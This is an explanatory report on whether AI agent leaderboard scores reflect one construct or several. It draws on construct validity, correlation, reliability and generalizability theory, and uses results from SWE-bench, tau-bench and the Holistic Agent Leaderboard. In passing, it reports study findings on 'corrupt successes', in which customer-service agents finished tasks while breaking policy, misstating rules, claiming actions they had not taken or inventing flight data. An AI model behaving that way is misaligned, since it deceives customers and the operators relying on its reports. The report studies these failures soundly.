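# Whether agent benchmark leaderboards measure one construct or several

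## What a leaderboard score is taken to mean

An agent leaderboard ranks AI systems by how well they carry out tasks, such as repairing software or settling a customer's complaint. The score is usually the share of tasks the system completed. Many readers infer that a higher-ranked system is a better agent. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls this inference a fragile shortcut. Readers who make it assume that the score reflects one underlying quality, or at least that the other things a user cares about rise and fall with the score.

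A small experiment shows how the assumption can fail. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models released in 2025 as customer-service agents in a simulated online shop. Mistral-Large-3 completed 68% of its tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. But another model, judging from the transcripts, found that Kimi had followed the shop's written policy in 73% of conversations and Mistral in 50%. When Cao and colleagues counted a completed task only if the agent had also passed six checks on its conduct, Kimi again scored higher.

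| Model | Tasks completed | Policy followed | Completed, all six checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The two metrics may disagree because one is noisy or because they measure different things. Mistral's lead in completed tasks is only seven points, the paper gives no error bars for it, and a second batch of tasks might have put Kimi ahead. Both metrics could also be sound, with Mistral better at finishing jobs and worse at following rules. It is harder to tell which explanation is right because GPT-5, one of the three models under test, also judged compliance. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of its assessments by hand and confirmed 89% of them, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the 23-point gap in compliance unless they fell mostly on one agent.

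### Agents and the benchmarks that rank them

A language model on its own only produces text. To do a job, it needs software that passes it the task, lets it call tools, returns the results and controls when the run stops. This software, together with its prompts, is the scaffold. An agent is one model run through one scaffold with given settings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for determining success, and a leaderboard is the ranked table of results. Each row therefore scores the model, scaffold and settings together. Huang points out that a claim about the model alone requires testing several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold.

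SWE-bench tests code repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 problems reported in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the text of the report and the whole codebase, and has to produce a set of edits. The problem counts as resolved only if the edited code passes two kinds of software test. Some tests failed before the human programmers' own fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after the fix and, as OpenAI explains, guard against edits that break unrelated code.

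AI companies long quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that human annotators had checked for clear descriptions and correct tests. On the SWE-bench site, one ranking accepts any agent, while another compares models by running them all through the same minimal scaffold. The setup can affect scores a good deal. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs, reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process.

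SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on its problems or solutions. OpenAI also audited 27.6% of the dataset, focusing on problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct fixes. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken as well.

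In tau-bench (τ-bench), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, who may want to exchange a delivered item or cancel a flight. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing records, and must find out through conversation what the customer wants. At the end, a program compares the database with its expected state.

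The database check covers part of the policy. An agent that grants a forbidden refund will normally leave the wrong record and fail the task, but one that invents a rule in conversation or misquotes a price may leave no trace in the database and can still pass. The answer key also has faults. The *τ-bench (airline, original)* entry on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

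The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the shop and the airline and adds a telecom company. It also lets the simulated customer use tools, so an agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode. Each of the 114 telecom tasks counts as solved if the final state meets set conditions, such as the customer's phone having service again.

### Utility, efficiency and integrity

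Three qualities recur in arguments about what these benchmarks miss. Utility is whether the agent achieved the task's goal, as the benchmark defines it. (Huang uses the word more as economists do, to mean success minus a penalty for cost.) Efficiency is how much money, time, steps or tokens (the fragments of text by which providers usually bill) the agent used on the task. Integrity is whether the agent followed its rules and truthfully reported what it saw and did.

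Cao and colleagues use six checks, four of which concern integrity. These four test whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether it described the policy accurately, whether it had done what it told the customer it had done, and whether the prices, dates and other data it gave matched what its tools had returned. The other two concern service, and test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered direct questions. Cao and colleagues call a completed task that fails any of the six a corrupt success, so the last column of the table above mixes integrity with something closer to attentiveness.

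Traits that are defined separately may still be the same trait. A model that understands its instructions better may for that reason finish more tasks, break fewer rules and waste fewer steps. Task completion, rule-following and efficiency would then be three names for one difference between agents, and a single ranking would cover all three.

### Validity belongs to the claim

Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists infer them from test scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that people are assumed to have and that their test performance is assumed to reflect. They imagined a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of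 what X measures. But the correlation alone does not show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead.

We can decide between the two readings with further evidence. Ambition becomes a poor explanation if X also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

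Readers can easily go from a leaderboard's record that an agent resolved 350 of 500 problems to the conclusion that it is the better software engineer. That conclusion attributes a construct to the agent. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct, so it is a property of the interpretation. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a tau-bench success rate could be fair evidence that an agent changes records correctly but weak evidence that it tells customers the truth.

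Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, later extended the idea to the use of scores. He defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. Buying a customer-service agent because it tops a leaderboard is one such action. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly advises practitioners to specify what the score or ranking is supposed to mean, then look for sources of uncertainty that interfere with that interpretation.

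### Correlation and rank correlation

Much of the evidence about constructs consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and near 0 when they have little or no linear relationship. The following example uses five invented agents.

| Agent | Success | Compliance | Rank on success | Rank on compliance |
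|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.70 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation starts from each agent's distance from the average on both metrics. Multiplying the two distances for each agent and adding up the products gives 0.070. The squared distances add up to 0.100 for success and 0.092 for compliance. The correlation is then

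r = 0.070 / √(0.100 × 0.092) ≈ 0.73.

Rank correlations ignore the size of the gaps and compare only the order. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference d between an agent's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 6. With n agents and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Kendall's coefficient, also called tau but unrelated to the benchmark, compares how the two metrics order each pair of agents. They agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two, B with C and B with D, so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. The same table yields 0.73 (Pearson), 0.70 (Spearman) or 0.60 (Kendall), so anyone quoting a correlation between metrics has to name the coefficient. If E's compliance dropped from 0.50 to 0.10, Pearson's coefficient would rise to 0.78 and the rank correlations would not change.

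Five agents is also a small sample. Of the 120 possible rankings of them on the second metric, 14 give a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or more, so chance would produce a correlation that high about 12% of the time.

A high correlation between two tests can count for or against a test's validity, depending on the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variation is unrelated to creativity as defined. The same problem arises when an integrity score correlates with task success, if integrity is defined as independent of skill.

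### How often benchmark builders check

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles presenting language-model benchmarks, all from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, but the bar was modest, since it was enough to argue that the tasks reflected real coding work. Only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which readers need in order to tell whether two tests of "reasoning" agree. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and without these a gap between two models could be due to chance.

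The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agent benchmarks are also only part of the review, which covers language-model benchmarks in general.

How the builders define what they measure is more telling about whether benchmarks measure one construct or several. In 61.2% of cases they described a composite. One example in the review is "agentic capabilities", which includes recognising a user's intent, alignment and producing structured output. Two agents can both score 60% on a composite while failing at different parts of it. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately.

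### What each answer predicts

Suppose a leaderboard scores thirty agents on at least two measures each of utility, efficiency and integrity. If all the scores reflect a single construct, every metric should correlate strongly with every other, even across these categories, after correcting for noise. Agents' rank order should differ between metrics mainly where their scores are close, and these differences should become rarer as the number of tasks grows. An agent's success rate should predict its compliance about as well as a second, equally precise measure of compliance would.

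If there are several constructs, two measures of compliance should agree with each other better than either agrees with success, and some swaps in rank should remain however much data is added. Psychologists test for the first pattern as convergent and discriminant validity. Factor analysis can also estimate how many dimensions a table needs. Separate constructs can still be correlated, as height and weight are in people, so a positive correlation between success and integrity would not by itself make them one trait.

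Correlations between scores can be misleadingly low or high. Noise lowers them and can make one construct look like two. A shared scoring method can raise them. For example, if one judge model marks both success and compliance and favours a confident tone, agents that sound confident will score higher on both. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two tests that should agree do not, the correlation alone cannot show whether the problem is in either test or in the idea of the construct.

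If the scores reflect one construct, a much larger rerun of the shop tasks with a different judge should put either Mistral or Kimi ahead on both completion and compliance. If they reflect several, Mistral could still complete more tasks while Kimi breaks fewer rules, whichever judge is used. The results from the original three agents are not enough to decide between these explanations, because GPT-5 leads on both metrics and only Mistral and Kimi change order between them.

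## Stating what is being measured before looking at the scores

Testing thirty agents instead of three would make the correlation between task completion and policy compliance more reliable, but readers would still need to know what it describes. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to decide first whether a claim concerns a criterion, which they can observe directly, such as the share of shop tasks completed, or a construct, which they can't. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers appear to jump from a broad concept straight to a test, often skipping the definition that would connect the two.

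Four choices determine what the scores can show about whether leaderboards measure one trait or several: what each row of the table stands for, whether correlations are computed across agents or across episodes (single attempts at a task), how the construct relates to its indicators, and which episodes are included in each average. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the scores can explain away almost any result.

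### A model or a complete agent

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, use this example to show that the meaning of the four-point gap depends on how the models were run. The gap is evidence about the models if both ran through the same scaffold, but if each ran inside an agent that its developers had tuned separately, it is evidence about the two complete agents, and the lower-scoring model may be the better one.

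Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy. The boundary separates what is being compared from its surroundings. The policy states whether evaluators match everything outside the boundary or vary it over a list announced in advance. Together, these two choices give four kinds of comparison.

| Candidate | Matched conditions | Conditions varied over a declared list |
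|---|---|---|
| Model in a reference scaffold | Which model does better in this scaffold? | Does the result hold in other scaffolds or with other budgets? |
| Complete agent | Which agent does better under common rules? | Does the result hold when outside conditions change? |

Any systematic difference between runs other than the candidate being measured is a confound, and some confounds are easy to miss. A provider's content filter may reject a request before the model processes it, and a simple success score will count this as the model's failure. One scaffold may repair a badly formatted tool call that another treats as an error. The choice of candidate also changes what an experiment tests. Rewriting the prompt tests robustness when the candidate is a model, but a complete agent includes its prompt, so rewriting it produces a different agent.

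SWE-bench's open ranking compares complete agents, and its shared-scaffold ranking compares models. Mixing rows from both in one table can create the false appearance of a general ability. For example, a scaffold that makes the model check its work before replying might raise both completion and compliance scores. The two columns would then correlate because some rows use that scaffold, but a reader who thought the rows compared only models would attribute the correlation to a general ability in the models.

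A shared scaffold may also suit some model families better than others. Zhu and colleagues concede this, and limit their conclusion to "under the declared reference configuration". When a benchmark changes version, as Epoch AI's setup did in February 2026, they recommend running a few of the same candidates under both versions. The two sets of scores should be linked only if every candidate's score shifts by about the same amount and their order stays stable.

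### Across agents or across episodes

Good typists may be both faster and more accurate than poor ones, even though each typist may make more errors when typing faster. The psychology paper *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* uses this example to show that correlations across people are logically independent of correlations within a person. The same is true of agents. In the invented table below, three agents each attempt 100 tasks.

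| Agent | Completed and complied | Completed only | Complied only | Neither | Completion rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Q | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Across agents the correlation between completion and compliance is 1, because the two rates are equal in every row. Within an agent, each episode has two yes-or-no outcomes. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the order of the table, Pearson's coefficient becomes

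r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For agent P this is (60 × 0 − 20 × 20) / 1,600 = −0.25, and Q and R also give −0.25. This pattern could arise if breaking a rule sometimes helps an agent finish. Pooling all 300 episodes gives −0.11, which describes neither the relationship across agents nor the relationship across episodes within an agent.

A buyer choosing between P and R needs the correlation across agents. If a company already uses Q, its manager needs the correlation within Q to know whether completed conversations still need an audit. The claim that a leaderboard measures one construct is about differences between agents, so the sample size is the number of agents. The 300 episodes make each agent's two rates more precise, but the correlation across agents still has only three data points.

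Correlations can also differ greatly between levels in real data. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examined whether language models depend more on their written reasoning when they are less confident in an answer. The correlation between confidence and dependence was −0.97 across languages but −0.01 among answers in the same language. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that such reversals and disappearances are most likely when people draw conclusions about one level from data on another.

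The choice of level matters for factor analysis because the number of dimensions can also differ between levels. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the same personality questionnaire 100 times for *Position*, a paper that argues against using human psychological tests on AI. An item about being inventive had a loading (the strength of its link to a trait) on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 across GPT-4's repeated answers. The human figure comes from differences between people and GPT-4's from variation within one model, so the change of level may explain part of the gap. Sühr and colleagues also point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few pretrained models, so treating each model as an individual would greatly overstate the number of independent cases.

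Episodes also differ in difficulty. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) warns that hard questions may require longer reasoning and produce more wrong answers, which can create a spurious link between length and error. Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes the effect of difficulty.

### Reflective and formative constructs

Suppose several checks of integrity hardly correlate across agents. Whether this counts against integrity as a construct depends on how the construct relates to the checks.

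In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators, as anxiety might cause both sweating and poor sleep. Sühr and colleagues write the model as

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the score on indicator i, ξ is the construct, λᵢ is the loading, νᵢ is a constant and εᵢ is noise. If the scores and the construct are on a standard scale and the noise terms are independent, two indicators correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. A correlation of 0.05 in a large sample would therefore count against the model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise expects different measures of one capability to share a signal.

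In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct:

η = τ + Σγᵢyᵢ + δ.

Here η is the construct, yᵢ are the indicators, γᵢ are their weights, τ is a constant and δ is what the indicators leave out. The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborns, gives zero to two points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A weak heartbeat is a bad sign whatever the baby's colour, so the total would be informative even if the five signs were uncorrelated.

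Low correlation between its parts therefore doesn't count against a formative score, but missing content does. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) treats a content check as mandatory for formative scores and only useful for reflective ones. The weight given to each part also matters. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A plain average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better indicator of intelligence.

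The claim that a construct is formative is more convincing if it is made before checking whether the indicators correlate. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* cites low correlations among withdrawal symptoms in newborns as evidence that a reflective model does not fit. That may be right, but the same argument could be used to defend any test whose items fail to correlate. *Dutch Translation, Cultural Adaption, and Validation of the German Pelvic Floor Questionnaire* instead bases the decision on the content of the questions. It considers whether the items cause the construct, whether one item could replace another, whether the items need to correlate and whether they share causes and consequences. It concludes that the construct is formative and therefore leaves out factor analysis.

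"Agent quality" can be formative or reflective. For a buyer who means value to the business, it is formative, because a drop in token use makes the agent a better purchase even if its compliance stays the same. People can dispute the contents and weights of such an index, but correlations cannot refute it. The claim that a leaderboard measures one underlying quality is reflective, because it implies that success, efficiency and rule-following rise together for a common reason. This claim does not require a literal "quality" inside the model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a construct can take its meaning from its relations to other capabilities, without anyone having to assume that it really exists.

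Integrity is a harder case. If it is a general disposition to keep to rules and facts, agents that score higher on one of the four integrity checks used by Cao and colleagues should also score higher on the others. In the shop tasks, GPT-5 leads on all four, with Kimi second and Mistral last. In the airline tasks, the order changes only on the check of whether agents had done what they told the customer they did. But this evidence is limited to three agents and one judge model. The faults behind the agents' corrupt successes also differ. In the airline tasks, false statements about policy made up 48% of Kimi's violations, while Mistral's most common fault, at 28%, was false data such as invented flight details.

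A company that is accountable for every broken rule can treat integrity as a formative construct and define it as the record of violations. The violations then need not correlate with each other, but two ways of scoring the same record, such as a judge model and a human reader, should still agree.

### All attempts or successes only

A success rate covers every attempt, but evaluators sometimes average an agent's steps over only its successful attempts. *M-Plan* (2026), a paper on planning by language-model agents, warns that an agent with a lower success rate may then look more efficient, because it succeeds only on easier tasks that need fewer steps. The following invented example has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks.

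| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | Completes all, 10 calls each | Completes all, 10 calls each |
| Hard tasks | Completes all, 30 calls each | Fails all, 40 calls each |
| Mean calls, successes only | 20 | 10 |
| Mean calls, all attempts | 20 | 25 |
| Mean calls, tasks both completed | 10 | 10 |

The weak agent looks twice as efficient if we count only successful runs, although it never does the same task with fewer calls. Across many agents, this selection effect could make one trait look like two by creating an apparent trade-off between success and efficiency.

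In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 27 models on 191 tasks, such as auditing expense claims, through one scaffold. Every model made more tool calls on average in failed runs than in successful ones. In neighbouring columns of their results table, the average number of tool calls covers all runs, while the share of calls that contributed evidence covers only successful runs.

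For stricter comparisons, Liu and colleagues use only tasks that both models solved. Over all tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 21.5 calls and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 17.3. On 91 tasks that these two and Claude Haiku 5.5 all solved, the averages were 14.5 and 13.8, so most of the gap disappeared. However, this method limits the comparison mostly to easier tasks. Routine work made up 83 of those 91 tasks, compared with 148 of the full 191. The full group of 27 models had only 18 solved tasks in common.

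Integrity has the same problem. Agent R in the earlier example complied in 40% of all attempts but in only 25% of its successes. Counting all attempts can reward inaction, since an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule. Kimi left out an average of 0.67 required actions per shop task, while GPT-5 and Mistral each left out 0.23. Counting only successes excludes violations that made the agent fail, such as a forbidden refund that left the wrong record. The choice can also change how serious a problem looks. Mistral's corrupt successes were 78% of its airline successes but 31% of its attempts.

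*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) studies agents that operate graphical interfaces. It computes success, time and tokens over the same episodes, including failures and timeouts, and separately labels any figures that cover only successful episodes.

### A specification for a customer-service leaderboard

The specification below is for an invented leaderboard run by a furniture retailer. The thresholds are judgements, but they have to allow for the number of agents. With thirty agents, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.90, even if the scores contain no noise.

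| Item | Decision before testing |
|---|---|
| Claim | One underlying quality explains why models differ in utility, efficiency and integrity. |
| Object | Thirty models in one reference scaffold, with at most three from any developer. |
| Conditions | The same prompts, tools, simulated customer, budgets and software versions for all models. |
| Episodes | 200 tasks, with four runs of each task per model. |
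| Level | Correlations across the thirty models. A separate table shows correlations within each model. |
| Utility | A database check, and a human verdict on whether the agent resolved the request. |
| Efficiency | Tokens and tool calls, with signs reversed so that higher is better. |
| Integrity | The share of episodes without a broken rule or false statement, according to a judge model and, separately, a second team of humans. |
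| Kind of construct | Overall quality is reflective. Integrity is formative, and the retailer's compliance staff review the list of violations for gaps. |
| Denominator | All attempts for all six measures, including failures and timeouts. Provider outages are listed and rerun. Jointly completed tasks have their own table. |
| Result for one trait | After correction for noise, every correlation between measures of different traits is at least 0.90, and every 95% interval lies above 0.70. |
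| Result for three traits | The two measures of each trait correlate at 0.80 or more, and every correlation between different traits has a corrected 95% interval wholly below 0.80. |
| Other results | If two measures of the same trait correlate below 0.80, the retailer repairs them before drawing a conclusion. If two traits merge and the third stands apart, the result counts for two. Anything else is undecided. |

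## Checking how much of a score is noise

Under the furniture retailer's rules, its leaderboard counts as measuring one trait only if every correlation between different traits is at least 0.90 after correction for noise. Without the correction, two measures of the same trait can appear to measure different traits, because noise affects each one differently and weakens their correlation.

Measurement reliability is the share of the variation between agents that would persist if someone repeated the measurement:

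reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores.

Suppose the agents' true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each agent attempts its own random draw of 50 tasks. The true variance is 0.08² = 0.0064. Luck adds about 0.60 × 0.40 / 50 = 0.0048, so the reliability is 0.0064 / 0.0112, or 0.57. With 200 tasks it would be 0.84. If the standard deviation were only 4 points, 50 tasks would give a reliability of 0.25. A benchmark can therefore become worse at separating agents as their success rates converge, even if its tasks stay the same.

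Some researchers also use "reliability" to mean consistency, which is whether one agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tests this by rewording instructions, inserting irrelevant text or renaming variables in the code, then comparing what the agent does each time. An agent that always fails the same 20 tasks out of 50 is perfectly consistent, but a leaderboard couldn't rank thirty such agents because they would all score 60%.

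### How noise hides a single trait

The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula in 1904 for the effect of noise on a correlation, known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Suppose the true correlation between success and compliance across models is 0.90, and the measures of them have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The expected correlation between the measured scores is 0.90 × √0.30, or about 0.49, which most readers would take as evidence of two traits. With these reliabilities, even two measures of the same trait would correlate at only about 0.55. The retailer also wants its two measures of each trait to correlate at 0.80 or more, which it can expect only if the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.64.

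Dividing the observed correlation of 0.49 by 0.55 recovers the true correlation of 0.90, but it also magnifies sampling error. With thirty models, the 95% interval for the observed correlation is about 0.16 to 0.72. Correction widens it to 0.29 to 1.32, even if the analyst knows both reliabilities exactly, so the retailer would have to call the result undecided. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the same true correlation would typically give a corrected interval of 0.75 to 0.98.

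Psychologists have met the same problem in tests of people's ability to suppress a response. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation based on realistic values from these tests. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Collecting more precise scores is therefore better than relying on a large correction.

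### Errors that two metrics share

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, which is usually false when success and compliance come from the same runs. For example, if the simulated customer gives a confusing answer, the agent may both fail the task and break a rule. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, explain that errors can correlate when two tests take place on the same occasion or use the same items.

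Write R for the reliability of each measure and e for the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₓ Rᵧ) + e × √((1 − Rₓ)(1 − Rᵧ)).

The table keeps the reliabilities at 0.5 and 0.6.

| True correlation | Correlation between errors | Observed correlation | After Spearman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
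| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

The first two rows look almost identical to an analyst, but the traits in the second row are clearly distinct. Sampling errors can also correlate negatively. For each of the invented agents P, Q and R, completion and compliance correlated at −0.25 across episodes. If both rates come from the same episodes, their sampling errors also correlate at −0.25, and the correction then makes closely related traits look more distinct than they are.

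In an example from Nimon and colleagues, average reading and writing scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlated at 0.90 across 13 states in 2011. They treated each state's average over several years as its true score and found a true correlation of 0.91, so the raw figure was almost right. Spearman's correction gave an impossible 1.33 because the reliabilities were 0.71 and 0.65 and the errors correlated at 0.84.

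Shared errors can also look like a general factor. In *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) added errors to simulated chemical measurements, including some errors common to every variable. The first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation, then explained more of the data. Only some variables contributed to it in the clean data, but all of them contributed about equally once the errors were added. A table of agent scores computed from one set of runs could show the same pattern.

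The retailer can avoid most of this by computing success on 100 of its 200 tasks and compliance on the other 100, then swapping the halves and averaging the two correlations. Splitting only the repeated runs would not be enough, because a model that happens to be good at a particular task may score well on both metrics whenever that task is sampled. Halving the tasks lowers the reliabilities, but it makes the errors from tasks and runs independent between the two metrics, so Spearman's correction can correct for them. The split does not help if a judge model consistently scores one agent's style too highly, because that bias is present in both halves.

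### Deciding what counts as noise

If a model does unusually well in one scaffold and poorly in others, the advantage is real for a company that will use that scaffold, but it counts as noise in a claim about the model in general.

Generalizability theory lets an analyst calculate reliability for either claim. It divides the variation in scores into variance components for the things being ranked, for each facet (a kind of measurement condition, such as tasks or scaffolds), and for their interactions. As *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains, a facet is random if the researcher wants to generalize beyond the conditions tested, and fixed if not. The analyst estimates the components in a generalizability study, then uses them in a decision study to project the reliability of other designs, such as one with twice as many tasks.

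The calculation also depends on whether the claim concerns rank or the score itself. A hard set of tasks may lower every agent's score below a pass mark without changing their order. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides by the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives a small example. The variance between the people tested is 0.25, and the interactions that can change their order contribute 0.09. Relative reliability, which concerns rank, is 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74. Effects that shift everyone together add 0.03, so absolute reliability, which concerns the scores themselves, is 0.25 / 0.37 = 0.68.

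Hardy, Azam and colleagues apply this theory to agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, published in October 2026. For one benchmark with nₜ tasks and nₛ scaffolds, they calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/nₜ + V(model × scaffold)/nₛ + V(residual)/(nₜnₛ)].

V(model) is the variance from differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. The two interactions are the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks or in particular scaffolds. The residual covers everything else, including luck in a single run. Each outcome is a pass or a fail, so Hardy and colleagues measure the components in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of success and 1 means 73%. On that scale the residual has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

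Take invented components of 1 for models, 2 for model by task and 1 for model by scaffold. With fifty tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 2/50 + 1/2 + 3.29/100) = 1 / 1.573 ≈ 0.64.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.82 |

Adding tasks barely reduces the noise, because almost all that remains is the 1/2 from the interaction between models and scaffolds, which only more scaffolds can reduce.

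If the claim is about complete agents, the leaderboard is also supposed to detect differences between scaffolds. If scaffolds add a variance of 1 and the scaffold-by-task interaction adds 2, the reliability of the agent ranking with fifty tasks is 3 / (3 + 7.29/50) = 0.95. Ranking the underlying models by the same scores would have a reliability of only 0.64.

The retailer runs all thirty models in one reference scaffold and limits its claim to that scaffold, so it can treat the scaffold as fixed. With these components and fifty tasks, the reliability would be 2 / (2 + 5.29/50) = 0.95, not the 0.47 in the table, and the retailer should use 0.95 to correct its correlations. If it later wanted to generalise to other scaffolds, it would be wrong to put 0.47 into Spearman's formula, because a model that suits the scaffold may gain on both success and compliance, which would make the errors correlated.

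### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most of the evidence in Hardy and colleagues' study comes from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, because earlier results rarely allowed like-for-like comparisons. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the paper's chosen models in the same scaffold. The dataset has since grown, and Hardy and colleagues use 29,923 runs covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks. They count each reasoning setting as a separate model, so GPT-5 at high and minimal effort counts as two of the 54.

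Their other 13 benchmarks come from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks taken from many existing benchmarks. The index has too few tasks per benchmark to estimate each one separately, so they use it only to check their results on pooling. The table gives their estimates for the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
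|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| AssistantBench | Finding information online | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA | Questions that need several tools | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Code repair | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| tau-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
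| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

Every benchmark ranks complete agents reliably, with reliability coefficients between 0.935 and 0.994. For models, the coefficients range from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise them by at most 0.097. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, so its problem is not a shortage of tasks.

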